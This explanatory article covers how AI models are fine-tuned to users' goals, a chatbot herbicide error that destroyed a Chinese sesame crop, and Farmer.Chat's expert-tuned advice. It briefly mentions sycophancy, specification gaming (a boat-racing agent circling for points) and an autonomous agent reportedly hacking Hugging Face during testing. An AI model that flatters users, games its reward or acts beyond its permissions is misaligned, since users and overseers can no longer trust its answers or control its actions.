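# Fine-tuning AI to a user's goals, and where that alignment falls short in practice

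## How an AI is tuned to a user's goal, and what "aligned" can mean

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to adapt a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, to a particular job for particular people, like answering customers, writing code or advising farmers. AI alignment is the wider effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides that effort into the technical question of how to encode a goal so that a system reliably acts on it and the normative question of which goals people ought to encode. Whoever fine-tunes a model has to settle both, because training needs a measurable target and somebody has to choose it.

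Take a wheat grower who types one request to an AI adviser: get me the highest yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harvest in tonnes per hectare depends on the kilograms of nitrogen fertiliser N that the farmer spreads on each hectare:

yield = 4 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

An adviser that takes a request for the highest yield literally recommends 200 kg of nitrogen, where yield peaks at 8 tonnes. But with wheat at $200 a tonne and nitrogen at $1.60 a kilogram, the last 40 kg cost $64 and bring in $32 of grain. A farmer who asks for the highest yield usually wants the most profit, which peaks at 160 kg. The farmer's long-term interest may differ from both. If the field has carried wheat for years and disease is building up in the soil, the best plan could be to sow beans instead of wheat this season.

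Some of the nitrate that the crop doesn't take up ends up in the neighbours' wells. If every kilogram spread costs the neighbours 80 cents in water treatment, 140 kg is the best amount for the farmer and neighbours together. Stopping there instead of at 160 kg costs the farmer $8 a hectare and saves the neighbours $16. Economists call the neighbours' bill an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people or animals outside the arrangement and that the user does not pay for.

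### What an AI can be aligned with

Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six candidates for the thing an AI should follow:

- Instructions: the AI does what the user tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the user meant.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the user's behaviour shows the user to prefer.
- Informed preferences: it does what the user would want if rational and well informed.
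- Interests: it does what is objectively good for the user.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Few researchers defend literal obedience, and he illustrates its danger with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. In practice, nobody can write down a broad objective that captures everything they care about, so the system optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. Gabriel warns that optimising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous by the true objective. The wheat example shows a mild version of this. Yield and profit rise together up to 160 kg, so an adviser that only compared 100 kg with 140 kg would give the same advice under either goal. The advice differs once the adviser is good enough to find the amount that maximises yield rather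 than profit.

Intentions are a better target, but a harder one, because the system must understand the culture and institutions that give people's words their implied meaning. People's intentions also don't cover every step of a task, and a system that works much faster than a person cannot wait for direction at each one. Some intentions are also misinformed or harmful.

One advantage of inferring goals from behaviour is that the data exist. But many different goals would make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem that Gabriel, following earlier work, calls degeneracy. A farmer who has always spread 200 kg may be insuring against a bad year or may never have calculated the best amount, and it's impossible to tell which from purchase records. Observed behaviour also doesn't show what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that revealed preferences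 may have no authority. People choose things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live (some of them malicious), and they adapt to deprivation, so someone who has known only poor harvests may ask for very little.

Correcting preferences that rest on ignorance or bad reasoning removes many errors, but not cruel or self-destructive ends, because, as Hume argued, a person can be fully informed, reason soundly and still want anything. Aligning AI with people's interests handles this problem better. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, nutrition, education, relationships) than about what is rational to want, and he treats "do not act against human interests" as a rough boundary condition for acceptable AI. But stealing can be in a person's interest even when they have no right to do it. This approach also requires deciding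 whose interests count, and whether future people and animals are included.

Aligning an AI to values could in principle address all of this. For example, Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else would let users direct the AI while limiting what they can direct it to do. But someone has to choose the principle. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find a fair way for people who reasonably disagree to choose principles, which is at least as much a political problem as an engineering one.

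Gabriel's list mostly concerns one person and one machine. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, also consider the other people affected. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on anyone else, and socially aligned if it pursues society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The system picks up correlates of race, such as names and addresses, and its hiring decisions are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Their example of a system that is directly but not socially aligned is a recommender that Mark builds to maximise engagement on a social network, and which he continues to use after learning that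 it increases political polarisation.

By these definitions, the adviser that recommends 160 kg of nitrogen has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. Moving from 200 kg to 160 kg also saves the neighbours $32 a hectare, so in this case serving the farmer better helps everyone. But if nitrogen were free, the farmer's best choice would go back up to 200 kg, and the neighbours would lose that saving.

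Direct and social misalignment call for different fixes. Korinek and Balwit trace direct misalignment to three steps, any of which can go wrong: the operator has to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. They borrow this framework from the economics of delegation, where an employer hires someone who knows more or has more time, and must give that person some discretion for the arrangement to be worthwhile. That discretion also allows a misaligned agent to do harm. Economists take a human worker's goals as given and design incentives around them, whereas the builder of an AI system has to supply its goals. Better engineering can therefore do much to improve direct alignment. Social misalignment typically comes from a conflict between the operator and others, and an operator who profits from the conflict has no reason to fix it. Korinek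 and Balwit look instead to social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology. They do not expect these to produce perfect social alignment, because a society can agree on only a partial ranking of outcomes.

### From the goal to something a machine can learn

The previous part was about choosing a goal. The tuning methods below convey that goal to the AI, and each one replaces the goal with something else that a computer can process.

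The simplest method is prompting, in which the organisation that offers the model to users (the deployer) puts instructions ahead of the user's message. These might tell the model to advise smallholders, answer in Swahili or recommend only registered products. Prompting does not change the model's weights, and the adaptation ends when the instructions are removed. The weights are a very large set of numbers that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The instructions stand in for the user's goal, and the model's earlier training determines how it interprets them.

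Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the weights. Someone collects example requests with good answers, perhaps farmers' questions with replies by agronomists, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. For a request x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the request and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.5 adds about 0.7 and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the total loss, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over all the examples.

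The user's goal is now represented by a set of example answers. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true or whether the crop grew. A correct reply in different words scores badly, and the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes in an agronomist's reply along with the rest of it. The loss also doesn't weight tokens by their importance, so a wrong digit in a dose may raise it no more than an unexpected adjective. Gabriel makes the related point that when a system learns by imitating an expert, the engineer doesn't have to write the principles down, but someone must still decide who the expert is.

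Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is a cheaper way of fine-tuning. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as before, and training then changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256. The deployer can store the small matrices separately and remove them to recover the original model. LoRA can be used with the SFT loss or any of the rewards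 that follow, and the model is then trained toward whatever stand-in for the user's goal that loss or reward uses.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and for many requests people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A reward model is a model trained on people's judgements to predict which answer they would prefer. It gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y), and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

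P(a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and an option that leads by two points has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A single score can't be interpreted on its own because only the differences between scores matter.

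Fine-tuning replaces the user's goal with a prediction of which of two answers a rater would choose. A rater can see that a paragraph on fertiliser is clear and confident, but not how its advice would affect the harvest. Pairwise choices are also a kind of revealed preference, so most of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences seem to apply, including that the same choices fit many different goals and that people may choose what is bad for them. When people choose what they like to hear over what is accurate, the model learns sycophancy, as ChatGPT's users found in April 2025.

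Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. In reinforcement learning generally, a system tries things, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make that number as large as possible. In RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is trustworthy only for answers like those the raters saw, and a model under enough pressure will find strange answers that score well and please nobody. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is the average of

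r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times likelier than it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.46 points. The choice of β has a large effect. If two answers were equally likely under the starting model and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher, the ideal solution makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier behavior but carries no information about the user's wishes, so RLHF optimizes for the rater's predicted approval within that limit.

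Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, reaches the same mathematical target by a shorter route. (It has nothing to do with direct alignment.) The ideal solution to the RLHF problem has a known form, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e to the power r/β and then rescaled. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's the awkward rescaling term cancels. That leaves a loss that needs only the pairs:

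loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It needs no separate reward model and no newly generated answers, so it takes less compute and is easier to run. It uses the raters' choices directly as a proxy for the goal, including the faults in those choices.

For some tasks, a program can judge the system's work. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run tests on a piece of code, or simulate a growing season and add up the profit, as the designers of some crop controllers do. The reward then doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and the system can practise millions of times. But the program is a stand-in for the user's goal, and the system gets no reward for anything the program leaves out. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing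 computer game in which an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated goal or test in a way its author did not intend. Korinek and Balwit would place the fault in how the goal was conveyed, since the designers knew they wanted the agent to win the race but trained it to maximise a score.

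Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that the choice of method leaves the choice of values open, so engineers could perfect the method now and add whatever principles people later agree on. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. But no amount of benefit elsewhere may override a right, and he thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system trained mainly to optimise will respect one. This matters in practice to the wheat farmer's neighbours. If a designer subtracts 80 cents a kilogram from the adviser's reward, the adviser will still pollute whenever the grain is worth more than that. Making it treat the well as off limits takes some further mechanism.

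### Whose wishes count

A commercial chatbot answers to several parties: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a service on it, the user who makes requests, and other people affected by the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its ranking of these parties in its Model Spec, and it issued a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, deployers (which OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

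OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. At the top are hard rules that no deployer or user can lift, mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophe or direct physical harm, on breaking the law, and on undermining the chain of command itself. Below them are defaults, which can be overridden. A model should refuse to help a user build a bomb, but if a user asks to be insulted for fun, that request overrides the default against abuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compared the October version with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

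OpenAI did revise its account of what it means to follow someone. In 2025, it described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasised models that understand intentions and values, so that they can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the Spec in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

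In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI has settled on intentions, with a limited role for informed preferences. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to reconsider, and to raise these where appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it later, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would later decide as a decision already made. An adviser built this way could tell the wheat farmer about the disease in the soil, but would still plan for wheat if the farmer insisted.

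People outside the conversation have a weaker position because they give no instructions and so have no place in the chain. OpenAI says this is deliberate. It wrote in March that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative. It reasoned that if a model obeyed only the instructions it judged good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on morality for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first counts as a violation. This example clearly illustrates Korinek and Balwit's distinction, since the user gets direct alignment while OpenAI leaves the harm to smokers to the law.

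The October Spec does protect third parties in other ways. One of its five headline values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Another principle is that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell the user about them. OpenAI moved this principle from the level that nobody can override to the level that users can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he passes on the opinion that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. For the wheat farm, these rules would seem to make a legal limit on nitrogen binding. Below that limit, it seems the adviser should mention the neighbours' 80 cents, but the farmer may disregard it.

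Conflicts between deployer and user are less clear. In the same March post, OpenAI promised never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and said it intended to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The first promise covers OpenAI's conduct in those products, so it does not by itself stop a fertiliser company from deploying an adviser that prefers the company's own brand. In such deployments, truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults than tone, and only an explicit instruction can change them.

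Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, draws that line elsewhere. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat a deployer's instructions much as a new employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, and to follow even odd ones if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Deployers may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them, for example by having it deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Claude doesn't take orders from third parties, but it should weigh harm to them when deciding whether and how to help. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest with the other side without representing that side's interests. Mowshowitz sees a difference in kind between the companies' approaches, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic describing a character, and thinks the October revision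 has, if anything, widened it.

Neither document describes what the models actually do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. It also notes that the update came after the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In March, OpenAI had explained such gaps by saying that training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation that comes up with real users. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

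## A chatbot's spray recipe and a lost sesame crop in China, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, eastern China, asked a chatbot how to get rid of the weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed the mixture it recommended over the whole field by drone. By the next day, the seedlings were dying across all 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). The estimated loss was 150,000 yuan, roughly $22,000.

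The fullest account, reprinted in 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), comes from a reporter for Lizhi News, a Chinese news service, who read the farmer's chat log. The farmer, whom the reporter identifies only by his surname, Wu, had used the app for more than a year to ask when to spray and fertilise. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that on the day, Wu first asked about weeds in his rice paddy, then about clearing weeds and pests from the sesame in one go, and then mentioned that he wanted to use a drone. The app produced a complete plan for spraying a hundred mu of sesame from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides. Lizhi News did not name the app, but 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identified it as Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

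Much of the English coverage relied on CTWANT, a Taiwanese outlet. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* used a machine translation of CTWANT's story, and International Business Times UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* also credits CTWANT. The story itself began on the mainland in early August. Translation garbled the names of the chemicals on the way, and the two outlets ended up with different herbicides, neither of them real:

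| Name in the chat log | Correct English name | Used against | Tom's Hardware | International Business Times UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | haloxyfop-P-methyl | grass weeds | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | "high-efficiency flupyridine" |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | fomesafen | broadleaf weeds | "flusulfasulfaether" | "flufenazate" |
| 噻虫嗪 | thiamethoxam | insects | "thiamethoxazine" | thiamethoxam |
| 甲维盐 | emamectin benzoate | insects | "methyl salt" | emamectin benzoate |

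The size of the field was also misreported. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which makes the field six times its real size.

### Why fomesafen kills sesame and spares soybeans

The evidence that fomesafen killed the sesame is strong but not conclusive. A pesticide dealer near Wu's farm told Lizhi News that the product is for soybean fields and must not be used on sesame. Agricultural technicians said it can also be used around some other crops, but only if the farmer sprays the weeds and keeps it off the crop, which a drone covering the whole field can't do. When Wu went back to the app and demanded an explanation, it also gave fomesafen as the cause. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop*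 (2026) reports that technicians inspected the field, which the Lizhi account doesn't mention. Diario UNO's *Perdió 25 hectáreas de cultivos en agricultura* cautions that no independent investigation has shown that fomesafen alone destroyed the crop.

Fomesafen kills broadleaf plants such as sesame, which is how several reports explain the deaths, but that explanation is incomplete because soybeans are broadleaf plants too. Fomesafen blocks protoporphyrinogen oxidase (PPO), an enzyme plants need to make chlorophyll. HRAC (2024), an industry committee on herbicide resistance, classifies PPO inhibitors as group 14. When PPO is blocked, an intermediate product builds up in the wrong part of the cell. In sunlight, it turns oxygen into a highly reactive form that breaks down cell membranes, and the leaf dries out. The damage can show within a day, which fits what Wu saw.

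The herbicide fomesafen kills weeds and other plants that break it down too slowly. Soybeans survive because one of their enzymes quickly attaches a small sulphur-containing molecule to it and splits it into harmless pieces, usually before the leaves suffer more than some bronzing.

The other herbicide, haloxyfop-P-methyl, blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make fats. It barely affects the form of the enzyme found in broadleaf plants, so both soybeans and sesame should survive it. The two herbicides together would make sense in a soybean field, where one kills the grasses and the other kills the broadleaf weeds. It looks as if the app gave Wu a soybean recipe labeled as one for sesame. A customer service representative told Lizhi News that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. The representative also said the company would look for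 the page responsible, but the reporter had heard nothing further by publication.

The damage may also outlast the season. 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official guidance for the northern province of Heilongjiang, warns farmers who have used high doses of fomesafen not to sow maize, rice, rapeseed, potatoes, vegetables and several other crops on the same land for a year. How far this applies to Wu's warmer fields would depend on his dose and soil.

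### A wrong fact and a missing check

Wu wanted to kill the weeds and keep the sesame, but he lost the crop. Two of Korinek and Balwit's three steps succeeded, since Wu knew his goal and conveyed it by naming the crop. The third failed because the system turned that goal into the wrong action, which by their definitions is a failure of direct alignment.

The app's choice of fomesafen was a factual error that seems to have come from ignorance. Nothing in the reports suggests that the app pursued a goal other than the user's, and a human adviser who confused two herbicides would be called incompetent, not disloyal. But a good adviser also knows that a mistake about a herbicide can destroy a crop, and checks the label before recommending one. The label lists the crops on which the product may be used, so checking it would have caught the error whatever the adviser had believed beforehand.

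It might also have helped if the app, which already knew the crop, had asked which weeds Wu had. If they were mostly grasses, haloxyfop-P-methyl could have controlled them, and there was no reason to add fomesafen.

If the weeds were broadleaf, he was asking for a kind of spray that hardly existed. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's main sesame-growing areas and found 86 species of weed and 15 herbicides in use. Broadleaf weeds were a widespread problem, which they linked partly to a severe shortage of suitable herbicides. An honest answer might therefore have been that no product was safe to spray over the whole field and that he would have to hoe, or spray between the rows. A rater who had not seen the field could easily find a complete plan more satisfying, and a model tuned on such choices would learn to supply one. Whether this happened here is conjecture,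 because the company has not explained how it trained the app.

The app's second answer is weak evidence that the model could have identified fomesafen as a danger to sesame from the start, because Wu had by then said that the sesame had died. It's much easier to pick the culprit from a list of four chemicals than to notice in advance that one of them is dangerous. A fair test would give the same model the original recipe without mentioning any damage. If it flagged fomesafen, then asking it to check every product against the crop before answering might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

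### A year of good answers and one line of small print

Wu told Lizhi News that he doubted the app at first, but that its answers were fairly thorough and over time he came to follow them completely. This is one man's recollection after a heavy loss, but the trust he describes was not foolish, since people generally come to trust a human adviser in the same way.

Even a good record can leave too much risk for an expensive decision. Suppose that Wu had followed fifty pieces of advice without a visible failure (the number is invented). Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one to the failures and two to the trials, which gives a 1 in 52 chance of failure next time. That risk is acceptable when deciding when to fertilise, but for a spray that could cost 150,000 yuan it means an expected loss of about 2,900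 yuan, far more than the cost of a phone call to a technician.

The record was also probably less reassuring than it looked. If fertiliser goes on a week late, the yield may fall a little, and the farmer will blame the weather or never notice, so fifty answers without a visible failure could include several bad ones. Good advice on fertiliser is weak evidence of good advice on herbicides, because a herbicide that is safe on one crop can kill another.

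A line in small type at the top of the chat warned that AI output may contain errors and should be verified. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that one sentence in the plan itself telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* stresses his failure to verify the plan. It suggests that a search without AI or a call to a technician would have avoided the damage, which may well be true.

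But a notice that appears above every answer doesn't help the user tell which answer is wrong, and it doesn't explain what to verify or how. It was on Wu's screen through a year of advice that served him well, so even a farmer who read it daily would have learned to ignore it. A useful warning would have appeared next to the fomesafen recommendation, with an instruction to check that the label lists sesame. It could have included advice to spray a small strip first, which would have delayed him about a day and killed a few plants. Or it could have given the number of Anhui's public farm advice line, 12316, whose staff told reporters after the incident that farmers can call about the choice of pesticides. But a system can only attach such a warning to a recommendation it identifies as risky, and one that wrongly classes fomesafen as a sesame herbicide may not flag it.

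### Other evidence on chatbots and pesticides

A single lost crop can't show how often such advice goes wrong. Tzachor and colleagues published an early attempt at a more systematic test in *Nature Food* in 2023. According to TechRadar's *Why general-purpose AI falls short in agriculture*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to treat fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize, and got highly ambiguous advice on pesticides. When they also posed questions a Nigerian cassava grower might ask, ChatGPT recommended specific herbicides but got the timing wrong, and following its advice would have killed the crop.

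Like Wu's recipe, the cassava answer was specific enough to act on but wrong in a detail that determines whether the crop survives. The models tested are more than three years old, so their failures can't be used to estimate the error rate of a 2026 chatbot. The TechRadar article, which calls the tests recent, is by an executive of OneSoil, a company that sells farming software and stands to gain if farmers distrust general chatbots. Cornell University, which has no such product to sell, also warns that AI systems may suggest pesticides that are not registered for the crop, as عرب 48's *توصيات الذكاء الاصطناعي تتلف محاصيل أكثر من 100 دونم في الصين* (2026) reports.

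Even a low error rate would matter because so many farmers now use these tools. The OneSoil executive cites a McKinsey survey in which about 17 percent of farmers worldwide used generative AI in day-to-day decisions. Many of them have no affordable alternative, since human advisers are scarce and rarely reach remote farms.

### Checking the advice against the pesticide register

About six weeks before Wu asked his question, Nanjing Agricultural University and its partners launched Green Shield, a model designed to prevent this kind of mistake. Xinhua's *China unveils its first open-source AI model for crop protection* quotes the project leader, Dong Shameng, as saying that general-purpose models give "sometimes risky advice on pesticide use". The team assembled more than 2.5 billion tokens of text from papers, patents, national standards and field reports.

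Green Shield also checks the model's draft advice. According to the developers, the system looks up each chemical in China's national pesticide registration database and compares the draft with the lists of banned products, approved crops and dosage limits. If a recommendation breaks a rule, the system blocks it and corrects the answer before the farmer sees it. With Wu's recipe, it would find no approval for using fomesafen on sesame (if the dealer was right about the product) and remove it from the plan.

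Fine-tuning on expert farming answers, as in the Farmer.Chat project, can make a model more likely to recommend a correct product, but it may still recommend a wrong one, whereas a lookup applies the same rule every time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tuned model recommends an unapproved product in 1 answer out of 100, and the check misses 1 in 50 of those. If the errors are independent, a farmer would receive such a recommendation once in 5,000 answers. But they won't always be independent. If the model mistakes sesame for soybeans, it will look up the wrong crop and the check will approve the fomesafen.

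In June the same university released a second model, for soybean growers. *开放式大豆产业大语言模型“问豆”在南京农业大学发布* (阿妮尔 and 严, 2026) describes a system that first works out what the user needs, then gathers and filters material from its own knowledge base, search engines and academic databases, and then writes an answer constrained by official data and technical standards. The first stage could in principle include a question about weeds, which Wu was never asked.

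The published descriptions of both models are the developers' claims. Xinhua gives no error rates for Green Shield and reports only that field tests will continue. A convincing test would include minor crops like sesame, where the model has less text to learn from and could easily give a plausible soybean recipe instead. It would also have to cover mixtures, because checking each chemical separately doesn't show that four of them are safe in one tank.

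A strict check also has a drawback for such crops. If few herbicides are approved for sesame, the system will often have to answer that it has no spray to recommend. That answer would have saved Wu's seedlings, unless he then put the same question to an app that gave him a complete plan.

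## Farmer.Chat: fine-tuning a model on expert farming advice

Farmer.Chat is a chatbot only for farmers, unlike the app that gave Wu his spray recipe, which answers questions on any subject. Digital Green, a non-profit founded in 2008, runs it and now spells the name FarmerChat. In 2026 Digital Green's staff published a detailed account of how they fine-tuned a language model on advice that agricultural experts had corrected.

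Farmer.Chat is meant to ease a severe shortage of extension workers, who bring agricultural research to farms. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) note in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* that there is fewer than one extension worker for every 750 farmers in India and one for every 1,000 in Kenya. These workers were the first to receive Farmer.Chat, and the Rockefeller Foundation describes a roll-out to more than 5,000 of them in five Indian states in mid-2023.

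Farmer.Chat has since grown quickly. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported over 1 million users in February, and its *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports more than 1.6 million farmers in six countries by June, with more than 8 million answers in 16 languages. These are the organisation's own figures. That is about five answers per farmer, so the average user has used the service much less than Wu had used his app after a year.

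### From farmers' questions to single facts

General-purpose models often give farmers vague advice, such as to apply fertiliser appropriately. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues at Digital Green (2026) wanted instructions precise enough to follow. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* gives the example of 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice, split between 21 and 45 days after transplanting.

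The team started with questions that farmers had sent to the service, used software to group them by meaning, and concentrated on the roughly 20% of question types that account for 70% of the traffic. Four experts with five to ten years' experience then scored a model's draft answers for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and local relevance. They marked what was wrong or missing and wrote corrected versions, adding details such as locally approved pesticide products and planting dates for Bihar, the Indian state the study focused on.

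Two reviewers independently scored one answer in five. They agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates, but less often on questions of practice, such as whether to use an organic or a chemical treatment. The team discarded answers that recommended a banned pesticide or left out a required safety instruction.

This produced 11,966 verified answers covering 60 crops. Singh and colleagues considered the answers too complex to train on directly, so they used a language model to split them into 110,723 single facts, about nine per answer. Each fact is one instruction that a farmer could carry out, with its dose, timing or method, such as "apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice". The process also merged duplicates, checked for conflicts, and sent the serious ones back to the experts.

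The team then trained the model to answer a question with the right list of facts, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 8. Training made three passes over 9,572 questions, and the team held out another 1,197 for the final test. Most of their results concern GPT-4o Mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. The tuned model doesn't look anything up, so the farmer has no source document to check a dose against.

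A second language model turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions, with instructions not to change the agronomic content. Of the three models the team tried, the best raised the average safety score from 3.44 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. Separating the two steps lets the developers change the service's tone without retraining it on farming.

### Recall, precision and the F1 score

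To test the result, Singh and colleagues built an evaluation method called DG-Eval. It splits the model's answer into facts and compares them with the facts in the expert's answer. A language model does the matching by meaning, so "three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days", but an instruction to apply urea at some point after transplanting matches neither the dose nor the date. Three numbers follow from this:

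recall = expert facts found in the model's answer / all expert facts

precision = model facts found in the expert's answer / all model facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o Mini's recall from 26.2% to 50.3% and lowered its precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. The F1 sums are:

before: 2 × 0.643 × 0.262 / (0.643 + 0.262) = 0.337 / 0.905 = 37.2%

after: 2 × 0.533 × 0.503 / (0.533 + 0.503) = 0.536 / 1.036 = 51.8%

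For a given average of precision and recall, F1 is lower when the two are further apart, so part of this gain comes from their moving closer together. Their simple average rose by less, from 45.3% to 51.8%.

If an expert's answer contained nine instructions, the untuned model would give the farmer two or three of them and the tuned model four or five. That is a large improvement for someone who needs both the dose and the date, but about half of the expert's advice is still missing.

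The lost precision means that 47 of every 100 statements the farmer reads have no counterpart in the expert's answer, up from about 36 before tuning. Some of these statements are sound tips that the expert left out, some are irrelevant, and some are wrong. Precision counts them all equally, but some do much more harm than others. A farmer who asks about aphids and is also told to water in the morning loses nothing, while an unnecessary second spray wastes money and half a day's work, and the wrong spray can ruin the crop.

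Singh and colleagues accept the trade because they think leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is more dangerous than adding something slightly imprecise. This seems right for irrigation or sowing dates, but it is less convincing for pesticides, since the dangerous part of the Chuzhou recipe was an extra product.

It's also unclear how much the model learned about farming. Singh and colleagues suggest that tuning may partly have drawn out knowledge the model already had, since untuned models tend to give short, cautious answers. If so, showing the untuned model a few sample answers or asking it for ten specific instructions might achieve some of the gain with less effort. The study gave every model the same prompt, so its results can't show whether tuning added knowledge or drew out more of what the model already had.

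### Why more data sometimes made it worse

The team also trained GPT-4o Mini on larger datasets that combined the experts' answers with synthetic ones. Software assembled some of the synthetic answers from manuals, video transcripts and web pages, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote the others.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000, expert-corrected | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
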